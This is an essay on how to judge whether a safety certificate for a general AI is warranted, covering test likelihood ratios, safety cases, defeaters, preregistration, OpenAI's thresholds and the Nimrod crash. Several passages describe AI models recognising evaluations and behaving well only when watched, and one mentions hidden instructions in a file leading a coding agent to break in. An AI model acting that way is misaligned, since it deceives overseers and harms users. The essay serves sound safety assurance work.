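# How to tell a warranted safety certificate for a general AI from wishful thinking

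## What a safety certificate claims, and how it can be wrong

A general AI is a system that can take on a wide, open-ended range of tasks. Current examples are the large language models that companies release as assistants and programming agents. Certifying a general AI means declaring that a stated system is acceptably safe for a stated use, as a basis for some action, usually releasing it to customers or the developer's own staff. Sometimes an outside body makes the declaration, but often the developer makes it alone.

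Engineering standards define certification a little more narrowly. The IEC, an international standards body for electrical technology, defines "attestation" as a statement, following a review, "that fulfilment of specified requirements has been demonstrated". Its online vocabulary, Electropedia, reserves "certification" for attestation by a third party. Demonstration is the demanding part, because a certifier who knows of no problem hasn't thereby shown that the requirements are met. The requirements must also be written down, and nobody has yet written a list of requirements that would make a general AI safe if it met them all.

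Declaring an AI safe can have serious consequences. California's governor signed SB 813, a law on the independent assessment of AI, on 9 September 2026. The bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes an early draft that would have let private bodies certify AI models as safe. If a developer was sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. A mistaken certificate could therefore have let an unsafe model out and also made it harder for people to win damages. Legislators dropped both the certification and the presumption. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets up a voluntary scheme, disclaims any state endorsement of any AI system, and makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

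### Why generality makes the claim hard

An engineer who certifies a lift knows what it is for and can list the loads it will carry, but nobody can list all the uses of a general AI. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) expect that the setting to assess will often be a widespread release in which many people use the system however they like. Any set of tests then covers only a sample of those uses, and the certifier has to argue from the results that the system is also safe on tasks nobody tested.

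A certificate also asserts more than a test measures. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) separates descriptive claims, such as a model's score on a benchmark, from normative ones, such as the claim that the model is "safe enough" for release. Getting from the score to the normative claim requires an argument for why that score, on those questions, bears on that release.

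The claim often covers the system's aims or reasoning as well as its outputs. In the version of its safety policy that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed, Anthropic promised "an affirmative case" about the risks "from models pursuing misaligned goals" once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. (The assessment gave the policy 10% for evidence that its assurance processes would be enough, because the policy set out no process for collecting any.) A certifier can read every test result correctly and still be wrong about the system's aims, because a system with the intended aims can produce the same test transcripts as one with other aims that behaves well under observation. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Vishwarupe and colleagues quote, concludes that models now "distinguish between evaluation and deployment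 contexts and alter their behaviour accordingly".

### Sincere belief and the power to refuse

A certifier can make two mistakes: certifying an unsafe system (false certification) or withholding a certificate from a safe one (false refusal). These definitions leave out what the certifier believes because it is easy to take a certifier's honesty as a reason to trust the certificate.

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician William Clifford describes a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner doubts that the ship is safe, but an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that it has survived many voyages and storms, dismisses his suspicions about its builders, and sincerely comes to believe it is seaworthy. The ship sinks in mid-ocean and he collects the insurance. Clifford argues that the owner's sincerity doesn't excuse him, because he "had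 no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford adds that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had been sound and arrived safely, though no one would have found him out. By the same reasoning, if a certified AI turns out to be harmless, that doesn't show that its certifier had good grounds for the verdict.

The shipowner did have some evidence, since his ship had come home safely from its earlier voyages. But every ship that sinks has come home from all its earlier voyages, so a rotten ship can have a good record too, and the record told him less than he supposed. An AI assistant that has served millions of people without a disaster has a record of this kind.

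Clifford was interested in the duty of the believer. For certification the more useful question concerns the procedure: would it have refused, had the claim been false? A cynic who runs a discriminating test issues a better-founded certificate than an honest enthusiast who runs an empty one. (The two questions do touch. Clifford also thought that nobody who holds a strong belief, or even wishes to hold it, can investigate it as fairly as a person in real doubt, so conviction may spoil the inquiry that was supposed to check it.)

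The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo makes the procedural question more exact with what she calls the severity requirement. In *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025), she writes that data are evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis has passed a test that would probably have exposed it as false if it were false. In *Statistical science and philosophy of science* (2014), she writes that "sincerely trying" to find flaws is not enough, and that people are not taking evidence seriously if they would have found some way to read the data as favourable whatever the truth was.

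### Two procedures compared

Severity, in this sense, turns on how often a test catches a false claim. To work out how far a pass should move anyone's opinion, a second number is needed, namely how often true claims get through. The likelihood ratio combines them. It is the probability of a piece of evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the claim is that the system is safe and the evidence is that it passed. Multiply the odds that the system is safe, as they stood before the test, by the likelihood ratio, and the result is the odds after it. (Some writers turn the ratio upside down. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts the unsafe hypothesis on top, so that in her notation small values favour safety.)

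Suppose one in five systems submitted for certification is unsafe. Procedure A passes 99% of safe systems and 90% of unsafe ones. Procedure B passes 60% of safe systems and 1% of unsafe ones. For 1,000 candidates, 800 safe and 200 unsafe, the results are as follows.

| | Procedure A | Procedure B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems certified | 792 | 480 |
| Unsafe systems certified (false certifications) | 180 | 2 |
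| Safe systems refused (false refusals) | 8 | 320 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.1 | 60 |
| Chance that a certified system is unsafe | 18.5% | 0.4% |

A pass under Procedure A barely lowers the risk that a system is unsafe, from 20% to about 18.5%. Yet the procedure would seem to work to the people running it, because it has a protocol and a report, and it rejects 28 systems in 1,000, of which 20 really are unsafe. A certifier who cited those rejections as proof of rigour would be sincere.

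Procedure B cuts the risk to about 0.4% but refuses 40% of the safe systems. A refusal under B is also weak evidence of danger. Of the 518 systems it turns away, 320 are safe, so a refusal means only that nobody has shown the system to be safe. B makes 178 fewer false certifications than A but 312 more false refusals, so it is the better choice whenever one false certification does more than about 1.75 times the harm of one false refusal. B is clearly better if the failure in question is a mass-casualty attack, but A may be good enough if it is a rude reply to a customer.

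Strictness alone would not have helped. Suppose a procedure C refuses nine in ten safe systems and nine in ten unsafe ones. Its likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so the systems it passes are as risky as the ones submitted to it. Kaur makes the same point about red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model on purpose to see whether it will do harm. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable ones, a failed attack is no evidence about which kind of model was attacked.

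People use "false-certification rate" for two different numbers, which are easy to confuse. The first is the chance that an unsafe system passes, which Kaur calls the "false-certification probability". For procedure A, it is 90%. The second is the chance that a system that has passed is unsafe, which is 18.5%. The second number sounds far more reassuring, but it is low almost entirely because of the assumption that four in five systems were safe to begin with.

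Wishful thinking enters through that assumption. Suppose one certifier starts by putting the risk at 1% and another at 50%. After watching the same system pass procedure A, they put it at 0.9% and 48%, so each has kept roughly the same opinion. Under procedure B, they end at about 0.02% and 1.6%. They still disagree, but the second certifier now thinks the risk is much lower.

These pass rates are all stipulated. In practice someone has to measure them, and the rate for unsafe systems is harder to measure because it requires an unsafe system to test on. Kaur calls for a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, and observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedure catches them. Even a measured rate may make the procedure look more reliable than it is. If the real target recognises the test and adjusts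 its behaviour, while the reference model does not, the procedure will catch the target less often than it caught the reference model.

*Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (2026) tests a procedure like B in a narrower field and counts both kinds of result. A language model proposes a physical design, and a separate program decides whether to certify it, computing the certified quantity from the fixed inputs rather than accepting the model's figure. In tests of two models on 25 physically impossible goals each, the program issued no false certificates, whereas a looser checker that accepted the model's figure certified impossible goals with both. The program certified 44 of 50 feasible goals when Google's Gemini proposed the designs but only 33 when the weaker Llama 3.3 70B did, because a weaker model stalls more often and the system then issues no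 certificate. Twenty-five goals is a small sample, though the result depends more on how the checker works than on the count. A larger reservation is that a program can compute the answer in physical design from known equations, but no one has an equation for whether a general AI has the aims its makers intended.

### Yudkowsky's account of his own plans

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, gave an early statement of the problem for general AI in a 2008 blog post about his own mistake, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He had drawn up proposals for building a general AI in 1997. Looking back at them in late 2002, he concluded that, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have ended in catastrophe.

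The post is useful here because it describes the reasoning that had kept him going. By 2001 he had noticed the problem of making such a system friendly to people, and he had careful arguments for why going ahead at full speed was still the wisest course. Those arguments claimed to account for the risk of a fundamental mistake and gave reasons for tolerating it, but the plan still had no point at which it could fail. Stopping would have meant saying "I'm not ready", which would have lost him a great deal of status among people who wanted to see code. He also came to think that he had been treating his ignorance as an argument, because someone who does not know the rules cannot estimate the penalty for not knowing them. The only policy that would have saved him, he decided, was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

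The post is one man's recollection of a system that nobody built, so it cannot establish that the 1997 design was dangerous. It is better evidence for the more modest claim that a person can explicitly acknowledge a risk, argue about it carefully, and still follow something like procedure A.

Readers objected at the time. One, whom another commenter addresses as Shane Legg (later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind), replied that anyone who tries to solve safety without a concrete design will probably miss important things, and that people who did not wait will overtake them anyway. The second point implies a harm missing from the table, since a false refusal may let a less careful developer get there first. Another commenter answered that getting there sooner is no use unless the plan is known to lead to a good outcome. People still disagree about whether refusal should be the default.

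Yudkowsky had already given this warning in general terms. The 2006 draft of his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* opens by stating that the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it" (Yudkowsky 2006). The chapter was published in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophic risks (Yudkowsky 2008), and part of it reappeared in 2012 as *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. Colin Allen replied that the warnings could hardly be faulted as rules of thumb but, like a stockbroker's "buy low, sell high", gave no practical advice. His objection is hard to dismiss, and it also applies to the rule about safe ground, which doesn't specify what would count as knowing.

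### The safety case

Other industries had been working on that practical question for decades, and their main answer is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Buhl and colleagues trace it to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance used to mean following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that a company could obey every rule without asking whether its plant was safe. A company writing a safety case has to answer that question, and the practice has since spread to fields such as nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles. The developer states an objective (in one illustration for AI, less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more), the setting in which the claim holds, the argument that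 the system meets the objective, and the evidence for each step. A reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are specific reasons a step may fail, before the case goes to whoever decides. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument convinces them. Critics have long said that safety cases breed false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and just as hard to review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works. They add that most practitioners consider it effective, but people can be confident without good grounds, as the shipowner was.

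## Stating the claim and the grounds for refusal before testing

A safety case needs a claim at the top, and "the model is safe" won't do. No test result contradicts it, because anyone who wants to keep believing it after a bad result can reply that the harm was small or that nobody would really use the system that way. Suppose a company has built a coding agent, a language model connected to software tools so that it can write, run and change programs on a customer's computers. The company might certify this instead:

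> Version 4.2 of the agent, used by business customers on their own code, with the listed tools and with its memory on, has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of breaking into a computer its user has no right to enter and causing more than $1 million in losses. The claim holds for six months.

### What each part of the claim fixes

The claim names a version, tools and memory because a language model on its own only produces text. It can damage a computer only through its tools, so a company that tests the agent without internet access learns little about the same agent with it. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, a tester who always starts with empty notes sees only the agent that a customer gets on the first day. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets Californian and European rules on severe AI risks, treats the result of any single attempt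 to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, since better tools and techniques may draw out more.

The setting, "business customers on their own code", has to cover whatever customers can do with the agent, whether or not their contracts allow it. If the contract forbids using the agent on hospital systems but nothing prevents it, the setting includes hospital systems. The company can either block such uses by technical means or defend a claim that covers them.

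The claim should next specify the harm and its size. OpenAI classes a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, "arising from a single incident". The single-incident condition matters a lot for a coding agent. If the agent wiped the databases of 40,000 customers at a cost of $50,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, but whether that exceeded the threshold would depend on whether it was counted as one incident or 40,000. That question is much easier to settle honestly before the harm has happened.

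The tolerated probability needs a unit of time or use. If customers start a million sessions a day, a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster per session adds up to roughly a 31% chance per year. To stay under 1 in 1,000 per year, the agent would need a risk below about one in 365 billion per session. The company can't calculate whether 1 in 1,000 is the right limit, since that depends on how bad the harm is and who bears it. In the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, one reader asked how certain Yudkowsky would want to be before switching on his own AI, and suggested 99.9% or 99.99%. The accepted risk is ten times higher at 99.9% than at 99.99%, but a company could call its AI "safe" at either level.

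The claim also needs an end date, because customers, attackers and tools all change. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the risk reports on its most capable models. It may skip an update if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The coding agent's certificate would lapse after six months even in those cases, and sooner if the company added a tool.

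Finally, the company writes down what would make it refuse. For this agent the list might read:

- In any of 2,000 test sessions, the agent tries to enter a computer without permission.
- The same tests miss more than one in ten of the versions of the agent that the company has deliberately trained to do this.
- Someone changes the agent after testing has begun.
- The company skips a planned test, or can't interpret its result.

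The deliberately trained versions are the positive control that Kaur called for, and they keep a test that could not have found a problem from counting as a pass. The last item is the easiest to leave out, but without it the company could avoid a refusal by cancelling any test that looked likely to lead to one.

These conditions mean that the company can fail to get the certificate, but they don't yet show that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 per year. An agent could avoid all four and still be too dangerous, for instance if it recognised the tests.

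### Why the company has to commit before it sees the results

Suppose the tests are over and the agent has tried to enter a forbidden computer in 3 of the 2,000 sessions. The team investigates and sets all three aside, because in one the instructions were ambiguous about which computers belonged to the customer, in another the agent looked at a list of files and left, and the third used an outdated tool. These explanations may be true and the team may be sincere, but nobody has examined the other 1,997 sessions with the same care. Some of those may have been clean only because the instructions stated the boundary more plainly than a real customer would.

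Choosing the test after seeing the results does even more damage. Suppose an unsafe agent has a 50% chance of passing each of five independent tests. A team that must report the test it named beforehand will report a pass half the time, but a team that can pick its headline test after seeing all five results will have a pass to report 97% of the time. Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If an unsafe agent has a 10% chance of passing and the company may make five independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 41%. Both practices make the procedure much less reliable, even though the individual tests are as good as before.

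Medical researchers have long had this problem. A trial of a heart drug can measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and artery width, and a researcher who names the main outcome at the end can pick the one that improved. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Thirty were published before 2000, and researchers had registered none of them in advance. Researchers had registered all 25 of the later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where they had to declare their main outcome ahead of time.

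Seventeen of the 30 earlier trials (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 later ones (8%). But 12 of the later trials showed a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome at the end, almost half might have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate.

This suggests, but doesn't prove, that registration caused the drop. All the trials in the sample from after 2000 were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed at about the same time. Kaplan and Irvin give reasons to doubt some other explanations. For example, researchers compared the treatment with a placebo about as often in both periods (60% and 64%), so a shift away from placebo comparisons doesn't explain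 the drop. But other changes could still explain it. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for any new treatment to show a benefit, and the NHLBI had become directly involved in running nearly 80% of the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design doesn't allow causal inferences.

Evidence from psychology is less encouraging. *Preregistration in practice* compared psychology studies that had won a prize or badge for registering their plans with similar unregistered studies. The registered studies had larger samples and more often included a sample size calculation, but, contrary to the researchers' expectations, they did not report a lower share of positive results. The evidence is more encouraging for registered reports, a stricter format in which reviewers judge the plan before there are any results. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and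 Other Obstacles to Replicability*, a neuroscience review, notes that registered reports tend to have fewer positive findings. It also describes an experiment in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics and rated the registered reports much higher for rigour. However, scientists who volunteer for the stricter format may be more careful to begin with.

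Filing a plan may do little unless somebody reads it and can object. If so, the coding company would gain more from showing its refusal conditions to a critical outsider before testing than from storing a dated copy on its own server. The company can still change its mind after committing early. If the instructions in one session really were ambiguous, it can record the problem, rewrite the test and run it again on fresh sessions, as long as anyone reading the certificate can see that this was a second attempt.

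### The case for refusing by default

Under the refusal list, an uninterpretable result is a reason to refuse certification. The list could instead have had the company certify the agent unless a test showed it to be dangerous. Yudkowsky's remark about the penalty for not knowing the rules supports refusal. A certifier who decides that a risk is worth taking has to estimate it, and that estimate comes from the same incomplete understanding of the system that made the result hard to interpret. The people he argued with in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* replied that they did not *know* their designs couldn't work, as if that were a reason to build them.

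Yudkowsky added another argument in early 2013, when he replied to Kaj Sotala about *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a blog post Sotala had co-written. SI was the Singularity Institute, the research group where Yudkowsky worked, and its plan was to complete a theory of safe AI before building anything. The post recommended also working on rougher safety measures. Yudkowsky answered that a designer who is content with a method that seems 40% likely to work will never examine it closely enough to learn that the real chance is about zero. He said only someone "holding themselves to a higher standard" would push far enough to find the flaw.

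Yudkowsky's example is an AI that repeatedly rewrites its own program. If every rewrite carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the system's goals, the design looks excellent to anyone who examines a single rewrite. After a million rewrites the goals have about a 37% chance of being intact, and after a billion they have practically none. The arithmetic is the same as for the coding agent, with rewrites in place of sessions. A designer will do this calculation only after asking whether the goals will last through all the rewrites. It's a good example, though it depends on the failures being independent. The only evidence for the argument as a general claim about how people think is Yudkowsky's own experience. He reports hearing many proposals that he knew had no chance of working, though their inventors seemed to give them a 40% chance.

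He rejects the common description of his position as a demand for certainty. He wrote in the same reply that the idea was never "some imaginary 100% perfect safety concept". He was asking for a standard high enough to expose a bad design, and a written claim that states a tolerated probability of failure can also be such a standard.

### Objections to refusing by default

Sotala and his co-author mainly objected that a less ambitious strategy could offer a better overall chance of safety. If the search for complete safety has only a 10% chance of succeeding, they would prefer a strategy that promises 40% safety and has a 40% chance of achieving it, which gives an overall chance of 16% rather than 10%. They also pointed out that a proof of safety may contain mistakes and that programmers may implement it badly, so even the ambitious project would need rough safety measures as a backup.

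Yudkowsky's reply disputes the 40% figure. If "40% safe" really means almost 0% safe, the modest strategy yields almost nothing. On the post's own figures, the modest strategy comes out ahead as long as its product is really more than 25% safe, so 40% can be a considerable overestimate without changing the answer, though not as large an overestimate as Yudkowsky had in mind. Someone replied that the post had already granted his point for an AI that improves itself explosively soon after its creation, and that the disagreement was over whether the first general AI would do so. If progress is slower, people may have time to notice that a partial measure is failing and repair it. That seems right, and it makes the case for a strict default strongest where a failure would leave no time for repairs.

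Shane Legg objected that a small group working on a harder version of the problem, with fewer of the available methods, was unlikely to finish before its rivals. He expected solving safety to take longer than building the first powerful AI. If rivals finished first, the group's work would probably make no difference. If somebody was going to switch on a powerful AI anyway, he preferred one that would "only probably kill us" to one whose makers had never considered safety. He advised maximising the safety of whichever system came first.

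Vladimir Nesov, who had told Legg that speed is useless without a plan known to work, allowed that a plan *known* to have even a 1% chance of success should go ahead if doom was otherwise 99.9% likely. Yvain, another commenter, proposed that a careful group should continue its safety research until the last moment at which it could still beat its competitors. Carl Shulman agreed that cutting precautions to beat a more reckless rival can be correct, but warned that the argument "goes wrong when it is used in a biased fashion". In the 2013 discussion, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the institute admitted that the institute's design probably wouldn't be ahead of the others, but he hoped to influence whoever was ahead.

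An example with invented numbers shows what the race argument requires. Suppose releasing a system now carries a 50% chance of catastrophe, waiting would reduce this to 10%, and a careless rival's system carries a 90% chance. If the first system released determines the outcome, waiting is better as long as the rival has less than a 50% chance of releasing first. These numbers are all guesses, and a company that wants to release has a motive to overestimate both the danger of a rival's system and the chance that the rival will release first. Yudkowsky suspected that AI researchers could vividly imagine a competitor overtaking them but couldn't imagine their own mistake killing everyone.

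The race argument also depends heavily on the first system settling the outcome of the race, which the coding agent wouldn't do. If its maker releases it early, a careless competitor can still release another the following week, and customers then face both risks. Even where the argument succeeds, it justifies releasing a system whose safety nobody has shown, but not certifying it, because a rival's recklessness is no evidence about how the system behaves. A company in that position could release the agent and say openly that it has no certificate.

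Another complaint is that the rule can never be satisfied. One reader of the 2008 post pointed out that the same reasoning could have delayed the water wheel, since nobody could have proved that it wouldn't somehow lead to disaster. This is a fair objection to "do not proceed until the ground is safe" on its own. It is much weaker against a refusal that specifies a tolerated probability and a list of tests, because the developer then knows what would get the certificate issued.

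### Thresholds that treat doubt as danger

AI companies apply a limited version of this default to dangerous capabilities. They define thresholds, such as the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks, and promise stronger safeguards for any model that reaches one. A company can require the safeguards once tests show that the model has the capability, or require them until tests show that it doesn't. When test results are unclear, only the second rule requires the safeguards.

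OpenAI used the more cautious version in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes that level as the ability to find unknown flaws in secure systems, or to attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI stressed that its assessment was preliminary and that it had not classified Astra as critical, but it still paused any work with the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*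 (2026) reported that after further evaluations the company believed Astra did meet the threshold.

If OpenAI had waited for a positive finding, it would have spent those 25 days protecting a model above the threshold with security meant for models below it. The episode gives some support to the cautious rule, but it's a single case in which OpenAI made both judgments itself, and it can't show how often the rule restricts models that later prove harmless. The penalty was also milder than a refusal, since OpenAI could keep working on Astra under tighter security. OpenAI also hasn't clearly committed to doing the same again. In its governance framework, it says it has treated models this way "out of an abundance of caution".

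### Thresholds that no result can cross

A threshold can look strict but be worded so loosely that no result has to count as crossing it. A model reaches the top cyber tier in OpenAI's framework if it can produce working attacks "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out a novel kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Someone who didn't want to find that a model had reached this tier could argue that eight systems aren't "many", that the targets weren't properly "hardened", that the attack resembled an older one, or that an engineer restarted the program halfway through. The Astra announcement used a looser phrase, "without a person guiding each step", which would cover a model that needed one hint. The company could remove most of this ambiguity by naming 20 programs in advance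 and counting the tier as reached if the model breaks into five of them within a fixed budget and without help after the first instruction.

If a company measures how much its model helps an attacker beyond what is already available, each release raises the threshold and makes the next model look safer, because the released model becomes part of what is available. OpenAI avoids this in its tier for known biological and chemical weapons by comparing the help its model gives novices with the help they could get from tools that existed in 2021.

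It has a separate tier for new weapons, which a model reaches if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector". The choice of default matters most for dangers like this, which are the hardest to test. For a known weapon, researchers can give novices a harmless task that uses similar skills and see whether the model helps. For a new weapon, they have no known design to compare with the model's, and nobody should build the weapon to find out whether it works. If the company waits for a demonstration, almost nothing short of an actual attack will cross the threshold. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, a very capable model may cross it simply because no test could rule the danger out.

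A company can also write a precise threshold and keep the right to overrule it. OpenAI sets scores in advance that indicate when a model *may* have reached a new tier. If a model reaches such a score, the company consults experts and other evidence, then makes what it calls "a holistic judgment" about whether the model is over the threshold. This is sensible because test scores can mislead and an automatic rule would restrict some harmless models. But it also means that the company isn't bound to act on any score. It could keep the expert judgment and still bind itself by treating the score as decisive unless specific further evidence, listed beforehand, rules the capability out.

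The cautious rule needs that list too. A company that can't describe any evidence that would rule a capability out will restrict every model it examines. Its refusals will then be as uninformative as those of procedure C, which rejected safe and unsafe systems at the same rate.

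## Writing the safety argument and trying to break it

The company with the coding agent now has a claim to defend and a list of results that would make it refuse the certificate. It still needs an argument that connects its evidence to the claim. Safety engineers usually lay out such an argument as a tree, with the claim at the root, sub-claims branching from it and evidence at the tips.

The top claim is that the chance of a costly break-in by the agent is below 1 in 1,000 per year. Suppose the company divides the possible break-ins into three kinds: those a user asks for, those where the agent misjudges which computers belong to the user, and those where the agent pursues some aim of its own. If the chance of each kind is below 1 in 3,000 per year, the total chance is below 1 in 1,000, whether or not the three are independent.

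That sum is useful only if there is no fourth kind of break-in. The reason that justifies a step like this is called its warrant, and it is easy to leave out. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, computer scientists who have worked for decades on systems that must not fail, want authors to write it down as a "side claim" with its own evidence (*Assurance 2.0*, 2020). Here the side claim would be that the three kinds cover every possible break-in, which is false. An outsider could hide instructions in a file that the agent reads while it works, and the agent could follow them. The company has to add a fourth sub-claim and keep the total for all four below 1 in 1,000.

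Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". In a deductive step, if the sub-claims and the side claim are true, the parent claim must be too. In an inductive step, they only make the parent claim likely, so a reader can agree with everything written and still not know where the remaining doubt lies. When a team can't complete a step yet, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a side claim that reads "something missing here", with no evidence under it, as a reminder. Putting a step in deductive form doesn't add any evidence. A team could assert that there are no other kinds of break-in without having looked for any, but a reviewer would at least know which claim to challenge.

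### Evidence that could have gone the other way

The step from a piece of evidence to the claim it supports also needs to be justified. Suppose the company uses a program to flag attempted break-ins in the logs of test sessions. As evidence that the program works, the company reports that it caught nearly all the staged break-ins by version 4.1 of the agent. But version 4.2 has a new tool. Even if the program couldn't detect anything the agent did through that tool, it would have done just as well on version 4.1, so the result doesn't show whether the program would catch a break-in that used the tool.

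Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a similar example and conclude that the evidence is worth nothing for whatever has changed since the previous version. Their general rule is that evidence has to discriminate between a claim and its opposite, which is the idea behind the likelihood ratio. They mention Kemeny and Oppenheim's score for this, (p − q)/(p + q), where p is the probability of the evidence when the claim is true and q is its probability when the claim is false. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is zero for useless evidence. A pass under procedure A, which let through 99% of safe systems and 90% of unsafe ones, scores 0.05. A pass under procedure B, which let through 60% and 1%, scores 0.97. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend calculating the score, because they think most of the benefit comes from asking how well the evidence discriminates and answering "low", "medium" or "high".

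The question can also expose a badly worded claim, such as "The agent passed 2,000 tests." Almost any system will eventually pass 2,000 tests if its failures are ignored. The company needs to claim that the agent completed 2,000 sessions in a row without an attempted break-in, and that no other session contained one.

### Looking for defeaters

Once the argument is written, people have to try to break it by attacking its claims, evidence or inferences. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, calls a reason a claim can't be true a rebutting defeater, and a reason evidence may be wrong an undermining defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) adds the undercutting defeater, a flaw in an inference that lets the conclusion be false even though the premises are true. For the coding agent, a break-in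 during the company's own use last month would rebut the claim. The log reader can't see the new tool, which undermines the test evidence, and the hidden instructions undercut the division into three kinds.

A defeater can begin as a vague doubt. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes software for Assurance 2.0 cases that lets a reviewer attach a note such as "I think there is something wrong here" to any part of the tree. That part then counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top claim. The team has to investigate, then either change the argument or the system if the doubt is right, or record why it is wrong. For example, an engineer might show that the log reader works from the operating system's own records, so it detects a break-in whichever tool the agent used. The objection and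 the answer stay in the file for anyone who later has the same doubt.

The team's one other option is to accept the defeater as a residual doubt. For example, the log reader might miss whatever happens during the two seconds a day when it restarts, and the company might judge that risk too small to matter. No case could be finished without this option, but it also makes cheating easy. Once someone labels a defeater as a residual risk, the software treats it as false and it no longer blocks the top claim. Bloomfield and colleagues require a justification and allow the label only for insignificant risks, but the software can't check whether the justification is any good.

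*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same rule to AI: a safety case is incomplete until the team has dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Teams are therefore tempted to dismiss defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes that the team record why it raised each defeater, how serious the defeater is, what it assumes, and above all why anyone later dismissed it, so that a reviewer can check the reasoning. It also warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which are objections the team already knows how to answer. A team can easily list thirty of these and make the case look much better tested than it is.

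John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University organise the argument around doubts, in a method they call eliminative argumentation. Whoever writes the argument lists the ways the claim could be false, then uses evidence to eliminate them one at a time. Confidence, in Goodenough's phrase, is "absence of doubt", and the three express it as the number of doubts eliminated out of the number identified. By this measure, a team that eliminates all ten of the doubts it identified has total confidence, and so more than a team that eliminates forty-five out of fifty, although the second team may well know more about its system. The method is therefore only as good as the search for doubts, which is often done by the people who want the certificate.

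One way around this is to have somebody else do the search. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a separate team could write a counter-case, which they define as a full argument for the opposite of the top claim. The second team has the easier job because it needs only one strong defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that a wholly independent team may produce objections that are irrelevant to the original argument, and in 2020 they were still planning to find out how useful counter-cases are.

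### A safety case that nobody could fail

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated for the government, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. In Haddon-Cave's view, a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the crash.

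He blamed a general belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had been flying for 30 years. Clifford's shipowner reasoned the same way about his ship. Unlike the shipowner, the Nimrod's owners had paid experts to examine the aircraft, but their work didn't change this belief. People who are already sure a system is safe will treat its safety case as paperwork and an open hazard as an incomplete form.

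In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017), the safety researchers Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that makes people more confident without giving them knowledge to match. Even a careful, honest engineer can spend months on an analysis whose result could never have led anyone to change the design or ground the aircraft. A manager can check for this before the work starts by asking what finding would change the decision. If nobody can name one, the analysis resembles procedure A, which produced reports but passed nearly everything.

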